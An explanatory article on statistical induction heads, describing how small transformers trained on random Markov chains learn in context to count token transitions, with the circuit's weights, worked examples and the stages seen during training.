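# Statistical induction heads: how transformers learn to predict Markov chains and n-grams in context

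## The task: predicting a Markov chain never seen before

A statistical induction head is a small circuit that forms inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the sequence the model is reading and turns what followed them into probabilities for the next symbol. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, gave the circuit this name after training very small transformers on strings of random symbols and watching it form. Several other groups have since trained models on the same or similar kinds of data. For these strings, unlike ordinary text, a short formula gives very nearly the best possible prediction. Researchers can therefore measure how close a model comes to that prediction and which worse predictors it resembles earlier in training.

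### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the tokens that do come next. The loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. For each prediction, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

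Counting is a cruder way to predict the next word. To estimate the probability that "blue" comes after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, first consider counting how often the whole phrase occurs in a large body of text and how often "blue" comes next. Even the entire web is too small for this, because people keep writing new sentences. N-gram models therefore use only the last few words. A bigram model uses one preceding word, a trigram model two, and an n-gram model n−1. In a collection of 9,332 questions about restaurants in Berkeley, "want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, so a bigram model built on that collection gives "to" a probability of 608/927, or 0.66, after "want".

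That table never changes once the counting ends, but large language models can adapt their predictions to the prompt. If a prompt contains an invented name or an odd turn of phrase, the model raises the probability of seeing it again without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In a blog post about their paper, Edelman and colleagues contrast it with ordinary learning from data. Any training procedure builds in the assumption that patterns in the training data will continue to hold, but a model has to learn that patterns within a single prompt also tend to continue.

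### Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next token depends only on the current one. The possible tokens are also called states. A chain with k states has a transition matrix, a k-by-k table in which row i lists the probability of each next token when the current token is i. Each row sums to 1.

For example, a two-state chain might go from 1 to 1 with probability 0.9, from 1 to 2 with probability 0.1, and from 2 to either state with probability 0.5. In the long run this chain spends 5/6 of its time in state 1 and 1/6 in state 2, because at those shares the moves from 1 to 2 (5/6 × 0.1) balance the moves from 2 to 1 (1/6 × 0.5). These shares are the chain's stationary distribution, which holds less information than the transition matrix. A predictor that used only the shares would always give token 1 a probability of 5/6, but the correct probability is 0.9 after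 a 1 and 0.5 after a 2.

In a Markov chain of order k, the next token depends on the last k tokens, so the transition table needs a row for every possible run of k tokens. With three states, that makes 3 rows at order 1, 9 at order 2 and 27 at order 3. A bigram predictor suits a chain of order 1, and a trigram predictor suits one of order 2.

Papers in this field number n-grams in two ways. In the textbook convention, n includes the token to be predicted, so the k-gram estimators in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) use the last k−1 tokens. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, define a "conditional k-gram" as a predictor that uses the last k tokens, so their conditional 1-gram is the textbook's bigram. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, also mean k preceding tokens when they write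 of k-gram matches. The 2024 and 2026 papers use k for the order of the chain, while Edelman and colleagues use it for the number of states, as do the formulas below.

### What a transformer does with a sequence

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then revises those vectors layer by layer. Attention is the part that moves information from one position in the sequence to another. In the account that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, give of it, an attention head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. What position i receives from the head is a weighted sum of values,

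$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,\text{value}_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\text{query}_i\cdot\text{key}_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head compares the query at position i with the key at every position up to and including i, and a good match gives a high score. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Positions after i play no part, since otherwise the model could simply look up the answer during training.

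Queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, and values determine what information it takes from them. If all the weight falls on one earlier token, the head copies information from that token. If the weight is spread evenly over ten tokens, the head returns their average, which shows how often each token occurs among the ten. Attention can therefore count tokens, as this task requires.

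A layer can have several heads working in parallel, and layers are stacked. Each head adds its output to the vector already at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this running total, the residual stream, as a communication channel between layers, so a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first layer added. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into one score per possible token, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

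Queries and keys built from tokens alone contain no information about distance, so a transformer needs another signal for position. Edelman and colleagues use relative positions. In the conference version of their paper, they add to each key a vector that depends only on how many places back the key is, so a head can learn to look one token back, for example, regardless of what that token is. Most transformers also have feedforward layers, which process each position separately. In the main experiments, Edelman and colleagues omit these layers and use two attention layers with one head each, on vectors of only 16 numbers.

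### A new chain for every sequence

Edelman and colleagues train transformers on sequences of 100 tokens, mostly over two or three states. They generate each sequence as follows.

1. Draw a transition matrix at random, one row at a time, from the uniform Dirichlet distribution.
2. Draw the first token from that matrix's stationary distribution.
3. Draw every later token from the row that belongs to the token before it.

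Each sequence has its own randomly drawn transition matrix. The model receives the tokens but not the matrix, and the training loss includes its prediction at every position.

The Dirichlet distribution is a standard way to draw a random list of probabilities. It has one parameter per state, and these control how even or lopsided the lists tend to be. When every parameter equals 1, the distribution is uniform, meaning all possible lists are equally likely. With two states, for instance, the probability of moving from 1 to 2 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each row is drawn independently, so knowing one row exactly gives no information about the others. D'Angelo and colleagues also study a prior under which the rows are dependent.

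Averaged over all the transition matrices that might be drawn, every transition has probability 1/k, so a model can do better than a uniform prediction only by using the earlier tokens in the sequence. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, state the general principle that when every sequence has freshly drawn parameters, a model can learn from training only what the sequences have in common. This consists of the family of random processes they come from and the distribution over that family. Here, the sequences have in common only that they come from chains of order 1 whose matrix rows follow a flat prior.

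If every training sequence came from the same Markov chain, the model could store the transition matrix in its weights, much as the restaurant bigram model stores 0.66 for "to" after "want", and predict the next token from the current one alone. Even a transformer with no attention layers could do this. Elhage and colleagues show that such a model can only map the current token to a prediction, so it does best by approximating the bigram statistics of its training text, such as the tendency of "Obama" to follow "Barack". A low loss on a fixed chain would therefore not be evidence of in-context learning.

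Some tasks fall between learning one fixed chain and estimating a new chain for each sequence. Edelman and colleagues compare their task with one from Alberto Bietti and colleagues (2023), where all sequences share a single chain but certain trigger tokens have a successor that stays constant within a sequence and changes between sequences. To do well there, a model needs both stored statistics and information from the context. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses a fixed set of K matrices, which a model could memorise. When each sequence has a new matrix, a model can do well only by estimating that matrix from the sequence.

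### Three predictors to compare with

Three simple strategies serve as benchmarks for how well a predictor could do at this task. Below, i is the current token and t is the number of tokens so far.

The uniform predictor gives every token a probability of 1/k.

The unigram predictor gives token j a probability of c_j/t, where c_j is the number of times j has appeared in the t tokens so far. It ignores order, treating the tokens as independent draws. The best predictor of this type would combine the frequencies with prior knowledge about stationary distributions, but their distribution has no simple formula when the number of states is finite, so the unigram predictor uses frequencies alone.

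The bigram predictor uses the order of the tokens. Let c_ij be the number of times j has followed i, and N_i the total number of transitions out of i so far. Then

$$P(\text{next}=j\mid \text{current}=i)=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}.$$

The 1 in the numerator follows from the flat prior. Take two states, suppose the current token is 1, and let p be the unknown probability that a 2 comes next. Before any evidence, every p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. If the sequence has left state 1 on N occasions and gone to 2 on c of them, a chain with parameter p would produce that record with probability p^c(1−p)^(N−c), and Bayes' rule weights each p accordingly. The weighted average is

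$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{c+1}(1-p)^{N-c}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{c}(1-p)^{N-c}\,dp}=\frac{c+1}{N+2}.$$

The same argument with k states gives the formula above, and a Dirichlet prior with a different parameter α adds α to each count instead of 1. With no observations, the formula gives each state a probability of 1/k. As the number of observations grows, the added ones matter less and the result approaches the raw ratio of counts.

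This prediction is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no predictor has a lower expected loss, given how the chains arise. Because the rows are independent, only transitions out of the current token carry information about the current row. The expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true chances of each next token given everything seen so far, and the weighted averages just computed are those chances.

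Adding one to each count is called Laplace smoothing. In the textbook, it is a rough and poor fix for word pairs missing from the data. In the restaurant data, with its vocabulary of 1,446 words, it lowers the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26. The same formula is right for random Markov chains because their transition probabilities are drawn from the flat prior it assumes.

The formula is slightly off because it assumes that the first token carries no information about the matrix. In the experiments that token comes from the stationary distribution, so it carries a little. In the two-state case, after a single token 1, the formula gives another 1 a probability of 1/2. But a chain that starts in state 1 is more likely than average to spend much of its time there. Weighting the flat prior by each matrix's stationary probability of state 1 raises the probability of another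 1 to 1 − (4/3)(1 − ln 2), or about 0.59. Edelman and colleagues point out that the discrepancy becomes negligible as the sequence grows, and by the conference version they simply call the bigram strategy Bayes-optimal. D'Angelo and colleagues draw the opening tokens uniformly, which makes the formula exact.

### Ten tokens, worked through

Suppose a chain with three states has produced

1 2 1 2 2 1 3 1 2 1

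and the task is to predict the eleventh token. Token 1 has appeared five times, token 2 four times and token 3 once, so the unigram predictor gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). For the bigram predictor, the current token is a 1, and a 1 has come up four times before it. A 2 followed on three of those occasions and a 3 on the other.

| Predictor | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
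| Unigram | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bigram, raw counts | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Bigram, one added to each count | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |

The unigram predictor gives token 1 the highest probability because it is the most common token, though in this sequence a 1 has never followed a 1. The raw bigram counts give a second 1 in a row zero probability, which four observations are too few to justify. If the eleventh token were a 1, the loss would be infinite. Adding one to each count gives a second 1 in a row a probability of 1/7. The correction matters even more for rarely visited states. If the sequence had ended in a 3, the only evidence would be the single earlier step from 3 to 1. Raw counts would predict a 1 with certainty, while the smoothed formula would give (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

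### Telling which predictor a model resembles

A trained transformer also outputs three probabilities for the eleventh token, and the obvious thing to do is compare them with the rows of the table. The usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler),

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_j P_j\ln\frac{P_j}{Q_j},$$

which is zero when P and Q are the same distribution and positive otherwise. Edelman and colleagues put the candidate strategy in the place of P and the model's output in the place of Q. Imagine a model that outputs (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) on the ten-token sequence. Its divergence from the smoothed bigram prediction is 0.014, from the uniform prediction 0.070 and from the unigram prediction 0.259. On this sequence the model behaves most like a bigram predictor.

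A single sequence can be misleading, though. Here the uniform guess is closer to the smoothed bigram answer (0.14) than the unigram guess is (0.32), even though the unigram guess is better on average. Researchers therefore average over many test sequences and repeat the measurement throughout training. This gives one curve per strategy, and a curve drops near zero when the model's outputs nearly match that strategy's.

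Edelman and colleagues also use KL divergence for their test loss, with the true row of the transition matrix as P. Even a perfect learner cannot bring this loss to zero, because a hundred tokens are not enough to determine the matrix exactly. The divergence from the Bayes-optimal prediction can reach zero. Feder and Urbanke prove that, when test sequences come from the same distribution as the training sequences, a model's expected loss exceeds the Bayes-optimal loss by exactly the average KL divergence between the two predictions. Lowering the expected loss therefore lowers this divergence by the same amount, and only the Bayes-optimal predictor achieves the minimum.

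This readout has three limitations. It compares only outputs, and two models can compute the same outputs differently, so evidence about a circuit has to come from inside the network. It also ranks only the listed strategies, so a model may be closest to the bigram predictor on the list but match an unlisted predictor better. Finally, it can only distinguish strategies whose predictions differ. As the number of states grows, the stationary distribution of a random chain approaches the uniform one, and token frequencies barely improve on a uniform guess. With eight states, Edelman and colleagues had to lengthen the sequences to 200 tokens before they could distinguish a unigram phase of training from a uniform one.

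### Why so simple a task

Earlier controlled studies of in-context learning mostly used problems such as linear regression, in which the prompt is a list of inputs with their outputs. A Markov sequence has no such division, and its next token stays uncertain even to someone who knows the matrix, which makes it somewhat closer to language. The researchers control the data completely and know what the ideal predictor would output. The ideal solution needs only an induction head, so they can study that circuit in isolation, in a network small enough to inspect by eye. Every training run in the original study took under ten minutes on one modest graphics card. But the task is still far from real text, and Edelman and colleagues list its use of synthetic data among the main limitations of their work. With three states, a hundred tokens supply about 33 observations for each row of the matrix. Shakespeare's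 complete works contain 884,647 words, but their 29,066 distinct words allow some 844 million possible word pairs. No prompt could fill in a table of that size, so a model of English has to store most of its statistics in its weights.

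## The two-layer circuit that counts transitions

To predict what follows a 1, the bigram predictor needs the tokens that came directly after earlier 1s. A single attention layer has no good way to pick them out, because the vector it reads at each position holds only the token there, so a 2 that came after a 1 looks the same as a 2 that came after a 3. Edelman and colleagues trained one-layer models for eight times the usual length, with and without feedforward layers and with two kinds of position signal, and none noticeably beat the unigram predictor. In a two-layer model, the first layer can label every token with the token before it, and the second can find the tokens labeled 1.

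### How the circuit works

In the first layer, the head at each position attends to the previous position and copies the token there into an unused part of the current position's vector. Each vector then holds both the current token and the one before it.

In the second layer, the query comes from the current token and the keys come from the stored predecessors. The query matches the key at every position directly after an earlier occurrence of the current token. The values are the tokens at those positions. All matches get the same score, so the softmax weights them equally and the head returns the average of their values.

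This is how the second layer processes the ten-token sequence from the previous section, with the 1 at position 10 as the current token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stored predecessor | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Attention weight | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

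Three of the four attended tokens are 2s and one is a 3, so the average is (0, 3/4, 1/4). These are the raw bigram counts divided by their total.

### Weights that implement it

Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer with two attention layers and one head in each can count transitions, by giving explicit weights. Each position's vector has three blocks of k numbers, where k is the number of states. The first block holds the token as a one-hot code, which is all zeros except for a 1 in that token's place. The second block is for the preceding token and the third is for the prediction. With three states, a 2 that follows a 1 has the vector (0,1,0 | 1,0,0 | 0,0,0) after the first layer.

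The query, key and value matrices of the two layers are

$$W_Q^{(1)}=0,\qquad W_K^{(1)}=(sI\;\;0\;\;0),\qquad W_V^{(1)}=(0\;\;I\;\;0),$$

$$W_Q^{(2)}=(sI\;\;0\;\;0),\qquad W_K^{(2)}=(0\;\;I\;\;0),\qquad W_V^{(2)}=(0\;\;0\;\;I).$$

Here I is the k-by-k identity matrix and s is a large number. The three entries in each bracket correspond to the three blocks of the vector. In the second layer's query and key matrices, I marks the block that the head reads. In the value matrices, I marks the block that the head writes to, and the head always writes the token from the first block.

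In the first layer the query matrix is zero, so the token at a position has no influence on where its head attends. The position signal does all the work. It is a row of ones for the position one place back and zero for every other distance, which gives the previous position a score of s and all the others a score of 0. (This leaves out the constant √d.) As s grows, the softmax puts all the weight on the previous position. In the second layer, the score between positions i and j is

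$$\text{score}_{ij}=s\cdot[x_{j-1}=x_i],$$

where x_i is the token at position i and the square bracket equals 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The final linear map reads only the third block, where the average ends up.

The averaging is exact only in the limit of large s. For example, when e^s is 100, the four matches in the table share 98.5% of the attention and the other six positions share the rest. D'Angelo and colleagues therefore treat strict counting as a limiting case.

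Because softmax weights must sum to 1, the construction errs in two cases. If the current token has not appeared before, every score is zero and the second-layer head averages over the whole sequence. After 1 2 1 2 2 1 3, for example, it outputs the token frequencies (3/7, 3/7, 1/7), although the Bayes-optimal answer is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The second error comes from the first token, which has no predecessor. The first-layer head can attend only to the token itself, so it records that token as its own predecessor. Taken literally, the construction therefore counts a transition from 1 to 1 that never happened, and on the ten-token sequence it outputs (1/5, 3/5, 1/5). This error shrinks as the sequence grows, and a special start token would remove it. The language models that Elhage and colleagues studied have a start token, and their induction heads attend to it and contribute nothing when they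 find no match.

A trained network need not keep these blocks separate. Its value matrices can rotate the copied token into any directions that the tokens' own codes don't use, provided the vectors have enough entries. The construction needs six entries for two states and nine for three, so the 16 in the main experiments are enough.

Edelman and colleagues also define a smaller model that keeps only the two essential parts. A list v sets how strongly the first layer looks at the token itself, one place back, two places back and so on. A k-by-k table W sets which stored tokens match which current token. There is no softmax, so the model returns sums instead of averages. With v = (0, 1, 0, …) and W equal to the identity matrix, its output for token j is

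$$f_j=\sum_{t'=2}^{t}[x_{t'}=j]\,[x_{t'-1}=x_t],$$

which is the number of times j has followed the current token. On the ten-token sequence this gives (0, 3, 1). With v = (1, 0, 0, …) and a W full of ones, the same model returns the plain token counts, (5, 4, 1). The unigram and bigram predictors are therefore two settings of one small set of weights, and training can move from one to the other.

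### From averages to probabilities

The attention head outputs proportions, but a transformer's final softmax converts log probabilities into probabilities. If (0, 3/4, 1/4) went straight into the softmax, the model would predict (0.23, 0.48, 0.29), which is much too flat.

Edelman and colleagues avoid this by replacing the logarithm with a linear approximation, ax + b. The constant b doesn't affect the probabilities, because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, but the multiplier a does. With a = 2, the prediction becomes (0.14, 0.63, 0.23), which is close to the smoothed bigram prediction of (0.14, 0.57, 0.29), with a KL divergence of 0.009. The approximation never assigns a probability of zero, so it partly replaces the ones added to the counts. Edelman and colleagues report that it comes close to the Bayes-optimal loss in practice.

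It is still an approximation, and a fixed multiplier cannot be right for every sequence. Four observations and four hundred in the same proportions give the same average, but the smoothed prediction should be much closer to the raw ratio with four hundred. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy point out that a feedforward layer after the second attention layer can compute the logarithms, which no linear map can do exactly.

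### Counting and copying

This circuit was known before the Markov experiments, but it was described differently. Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer language models and named it the induction head. They wrote that induction heads find an earlier example of the current token, then "look at the next token and copy it". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, wrote the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head raises the probability of "sat", and then of each following word in turn.

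In the ten-token sequence, the last 1 before the current token is at position 8 and is followed by a 2. A predictor that copied the latest match would give token 2 a probability of 1. If the eleventh token were a 3, that predictor's loss would be infinite, while the counting predictor, which gives token 3 a probability of 1/4, would have a loss of 1.39.

Copying and counting nevertheless use nearly the same circuit. The first layer is identical, and so is the match between the current token and the stored predecessors. They differ in how the second layer spreads its attention over the matches. The construction above gives recent and old matches equal weight, so it averages over them. A head that copied the latest match would need an extra signal for distance, strong enough to outweigh all the earlier matches. Counting also requires the score of the attended token to go up by the right amount,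 while copying only requires it to go up.

The formal definition of an induction head does not distinguish heads that count transitions from heads that don't. Weights are hard to analyse in large models, so Olsson and colleagues define the head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to earlier occurrences of the token that comes next in the repetition, and it must raise the scores of the tokens it attends to. A statistical induction head meets both conditions, but a head can also meet them without counting anything.

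Repeated random tokens are also the standard way to score heads in language models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) computes each head's induction score by repeating a random sequence and measuring the share of attention the head puts where an induction head should attend, averaged over 1,000 sequences. This test can't distinguish copying from counting, because a token in the second pass of a random sequence from a large vocabulary usually has just one earlier occurrence, so both methods predict the same next token. Elhage and colleagues repeated their sequence three times, which gives two matches in the third pass, but the same token follows both.

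To separate the two, the same token has to have had different successors, as happens all the time in a random Markov chain. For a row drawn from the flat prior, two independent moves out of the same state agree with a probability of 2/(k+1), which is one half for three states. Copying the latest successor would therefore be wrong about half the time. (For ordinary text, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) calls the corresponding rate "reliability".)

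In the small Markov models, the predictions are direct evidence that the head uses more than one match per prediction. Late in training, their KL divergence from the bigram predictor is close to zero. A head that used only one match could not achieve this, because a single observation gives too little information about the row of the transition matrix.

Attention maps point the same way in a somewhat larger model. The experiments in *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) use an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained on sequences from randomly generated formal languages. One input ends in the letters "nh", and the head in layer 5 attends to every token that came after an earlier "nh". (The model matches two tokens because two earlier layers each pass information one place along.)

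Attention in large language models looks less like pure counting. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compares the attention on a token with the head's average attention at the same distance. Pooled over 1,024 heads, the ratio is 1.7 for tokens that came after a one-token match, 3.8 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a three-token match. Some heads also choose among equally long matches by their content, which counting alone cannot do. In an order-1 Markov chain, these preferences would waste evidence, because every earlier visit to the current state is equally informative. In ordinary text, a longer match is usually more informative about what comes next.

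### Attention maps before and after the loss drop

Edelman and colleagues plotted their model's attention weights for one fixed input at several points in training. At the start, both layers spread attention evenly over all earlier positions. By the end, every position in the first layer attends to the one before it. In the second layer, the input's final token, a 2, attends to the tokens that came after earlier 2s. In their blog post they add that these patterns appear suddenly, during the last sharp drop in the loss. The model's predictions shift from the unigram to the bigram predictor at the same time.

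Gibson, Cui and Reddy use the same observation to define two numbers that they track throughout training. The first is the average attention weight that the first layer puts on the previous position, and the second is the share of the second layer's attention that falls on tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Both become large when the model starts to behave like the bigram predictor. But the second number sums the weight over all matches, so a head that put all its weight on the latest match would score as high as one that averaged over them, and distinguishing the two requires looking at the model's predictions.

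Attention maps can also mislead because a second-layer map depends on the first layer's output. Edelman and colleagues warn that a different first layer can make the second layer's map look dramatically different, even when the second layer's own weights are close to their final values. Attention maps from a partly trained model are therefore a poor guide to which layer has learned its part.

Attention weights also don't show how much information moves. A head with nothing to match often attends to a default token whose value vector is small. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector before drawing the attention map.

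An attention map also doesn't show how a head arrives at its pattern. Elhage and colleagues call induction heads an "object lesson" in this problem. The second-layer head's pattern is easy to read, but it relies entirely on a first-layer head that seems only to look one token back. They also mention a second algorithm, available to models whose vectors contain absolute positions, that produces induction heads by arithmetic on those positions. It would give much the same second-layer map through a different first-layer mechanism.

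Interventions give stronger evidence, because they test whether the model needs the pattern. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested large language models, including Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, on sequences of words and labels. The researchers stopped selected induction heads from attending to tokens that came directly after tokens of the same category as the current one, but left the heads otherwise intact. In InternLM2-20B, doing this to 1% of the induction heads lowered performance almost as much as removing those heads, with a difference of at most 4.1%. The difference was larger when they did this to 3% of the heads. So much of these heads' effect on performance depends on this attention pattern. But because the intervention blocks every match at once, it cannot show whether a head copies one match or averages them all.

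### Tracing the circuit edge by edge

Gibson, Cui and Reddy applied a more systematic intervention to a small transformer trained on Markov chains. The network has two attention layers, each followed by a feedforward layer, or MLP. It takes sequences of up to 256 tokens over ten states and uses vectors of 64 numbers. Each part receives the output of every earlier part, so the network is a graph with a connection from each part to every later one. Counting the queries, keys and values of the attention layers separately gives 23 connections.

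1. Run the model on 512 sequences and record the vector that passes along each connection.
2. Replace the vector on one connection with its average over the 512 sequences, run the model again, and measure the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones.
3. Repeat this for every connection, and keep those whose normalised effect exceeds 0.25.
4. Cut all the remaining connections at once to see whether the reduced circuit still works, then try adding or removing single connections.

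The average takes away whatever is specific to one sequence but leaves a vector of the kind that the next part normally receives.

To trace the bigram circuit, they took a model trained on 1,024 chains and chose the moment in training when its predictions were closest to the bigram predictor. (With fewer chains, a model can learn to recognise the stored chain instead, using a different circuit.) The result does not quite match the textbook induction head:

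| Input to the second attention layer | Expected source | Traced source |
|---|---|---|
| Query | the current token | first MLP |
| Key | output of the first attention layer | first MLP |
| Values | the tokens | first MLP |

The first MLP receives both the token and the copy of its predecessor, so its output can represent the pair. The second attention layer matches and averages these re-encoded pairs, and the second MLP turns the result into scores. In the fourth step, the researchers dropped a direct link between the two MLPs that turned out to be unnecessary. They also added a link from the second attention layer to the final linear map, and this addition improved the circuit noticeably.

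Gibson, Cui and Reddy regard the two routes as equivalent in function. They suggest that the first MLP may clean up the pair or map it into a more convenient code, but the ablations do not test this because they show only where the information travels. Cutting connections one at a time can also miss a redundant route, because cutting either of two connections that carry the same information changes little. The fourth step partly guards against this by cutting all the discarded connections together.

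The task does not require passing this information through the MLP. The models of Edelman and colleagues have no MLPs, so their second layer must read the token and its predecessor directly, but the models still learn to predict almost as well as the Bayes-optimal predictor.

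## Training runs: from token frequencies to pairs to longer patterns

In Edelman and colleagues' training runs, the induction head forms late. Before that, the model's predictions match those of two worse predictors, first the uniform predictor and then the unigram predictor.

### Two drops in the loss

Edelman and colleagues train their main two-layer model with AdamW, a version of gradient descent that scales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. The learning rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵, and each update uses 64 new sequences. A run uses about 127,000 sequences, or just under 2,000 updates.

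The test loss drops quickly at first, plateaus at the unigram predictor's loss for most of the run, and then drops again to near the Bayes-optimal loss. With three states, the model is still on the plateau after about 92,000 sequences, but by about 121,000 it has the attention pattern of a finished induction head.

Two predictors can have the same loss but make different predictions, so the model's KL divergence from each candidate predictor is better evidence of which one it matches. The table shows one model's hypothetical predictions at three points in training for the eleventh token of the earlier example, 1 2 1 2 2 1 3 1 2 1.

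| Point in training | Output | Divergence from uniform | Divergence from unigram | Divergence from bigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) | 0.003 | 0.119 | 0.151 |
| Middle | (0.46, 0.41, 0.13) | 0.138 | 0.006 | 0.248 |
| Late | (0.14, 0.60, 0.26) | 0.176 | 0.379 | 0.002 |

The smallest number in each row marks the stage. On this sequence, the middle model is further from the bigram predictor than the early model is. In the averages from the real runs, however, the divergences from the unigram and bigram predictors both fall at first, with the unigram divergence falling much further. At the second drop in the loss, the unigram divergence rises again while the bigram divergence falls towards zero.

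Edelman and colleagues take all these measurements at the last token of the sequence, where the model has seen the most evidence. The curves therefore don't show what the model does earlier, for example after five tokens, when the unigram and bigram predictors both have very little data.

The two drops appeared in all ten runs with different random seeds, and only the length of the plateau varied slightly. Adding feedforward layers made the curves noisier but did not change the sequence of stages. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy found the same plateau and steep drop in their ten-state model, as long as the training sequences came from enough different chains. They also built a simplified model with only eight trainable parameters besides its position weights. Its loss also stayed at the unigram level for a long time, then dropped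 sharply to the bigram level.

### Trigrams and 4-grams

When the next token depends on the last two tokens, a model could pass through three worse predictors before it learns the right one. Edelman and colleagues tested this with three states and sequences of 200 tokens, which gives each of the transition table's nine rows about 22 observations per sequence. They used three heads per layer, because models with one head per layer did not reach a low loss in their runs, and raised the learning rate to 3 × 10⁻². The KL curves show four stages, with long plateaus and sudden drops between them, in which the model is closest first to the uniform predictor, then to the unigram, the bigram and finally the trigram predictor.

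In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion trained a model on chains in which each token depends on the previous three. In their plot, the plateaus in the test loss line up with the losses of the unigram, bigram, trigram and 4-gram predictors. This is weaker evidence than the KL curves, because it compares only average losses, not predictions.

The trigram experiments also included measurements of attention inside a simplified transformer with two heads in the first layer and one in the second, where the first layer's attention depends only on position. The model trained on sequences of 32 tokens over five states, with 128 sequences per update for 16,384 updates. At first, both first-layer heads spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens, as the unigram predictor requires. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the model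 behaved like a bigram predictor. Then one head moved to the token two places back, and the loss dropped to its final level. An ordinary attention-only transformer went through similar stages, though in some runs only one head had formed by the bigram plateau.

When Varre, Yüce and Flammarion added feedforward layers to a trigram model, the only plateau left between the start and the final solution was the unigram one. After that plateau, a single first-layer head learns to attend to both of the last two tokens, so the model never stops at the bigram predictor. The stages a model goes through therefore depend on its architecture as well as on the data.

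The trigram runs also show that "simpler" can't just mean "statistically more useful". Varre and colleagues point out that, with flat random transition tables, the token two places back carries as much information about the next token as the last one does. A predictor that matched only that token would therefore be about as good as the bigram predictor. But in five runs with different seeds, the model never learned to use that token before it had learned to use the last one. They conjecture that the reason lies in the network. The current token is already in the vector at the position making the prediction, so to match on it the model only has to fetch the predecessor of each earlier token. To match on the token two places back, it would also have to fetch something for the current position.

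### Do token frequencies delay the bigram solution?

Neural networks often learn simple patterns before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. This would explain the order of the stages. Edelman and colleagues also claim that the simple solution, which uses token frequencies, may delay the bigram solution. If so, a model should learn the bigram solution sooner when token frequencies don't help it predict.

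Edelman and colleagues tested this in two ways. The first version of their paper uses two-state chains and a setting p, between 0 and 1, that controls how useful token frequencies are.

1. Draw a number x uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute μ = x + p(1 − 2x).
3. Draw y uniformly from the range within 0.2 of μ, and cut it off at 0 or 1 if necessary.
4. Use x and y, in random order, as the probabilities of moving to state 1 from state 1 and from state 2.

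When p is 0, y is close to x, so the two rows of the transition matrix are nearly the same and the next token hardly depends on the current one. The unigram predictor is therefore nearly optimal. When p is 1, y is close to 1 − x, and the rows are near mirror images. Both states are about equally common in the long run, so the unigram predictor is no better than a uniform guess. The researchers trained models at values of p in between and tested all of them on the original distribution, in which x and y are independent. Models trained on chains with little unigram signal learned faster and had no long plateau.

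But p changes both the unigram signal and how much a model gains by using the transitions. We can calculate this gain for the extreme cases if we ignore the random spread of 0.2. The table gives the average loss of a predictor that uses the chain's true long-run token shares and of one that uses its true transition matrix.

| Two-state chains | Loss knowing the shares | Loss knowing the transitions | Gain from the transitions |
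|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rows (p = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Independent rows (original) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Mirror-image rows (p = 1) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

With mirror-image rows, learning the transitions gains more than twice as much as in the original distribution, which could by itself speed up learning. At the other extreme, the transitions offer almost nothing to learn, so slow learning there is little evidence about simplicity bias. A fairer comparison would keep the mirror-image rows but weaken the transitions. Limiting x to between about 0.16 and 0.84 would reduce the gain to 0.08, as in the original distribution, and token frequencies would still be useless. Neither version of the paper includes such a control.

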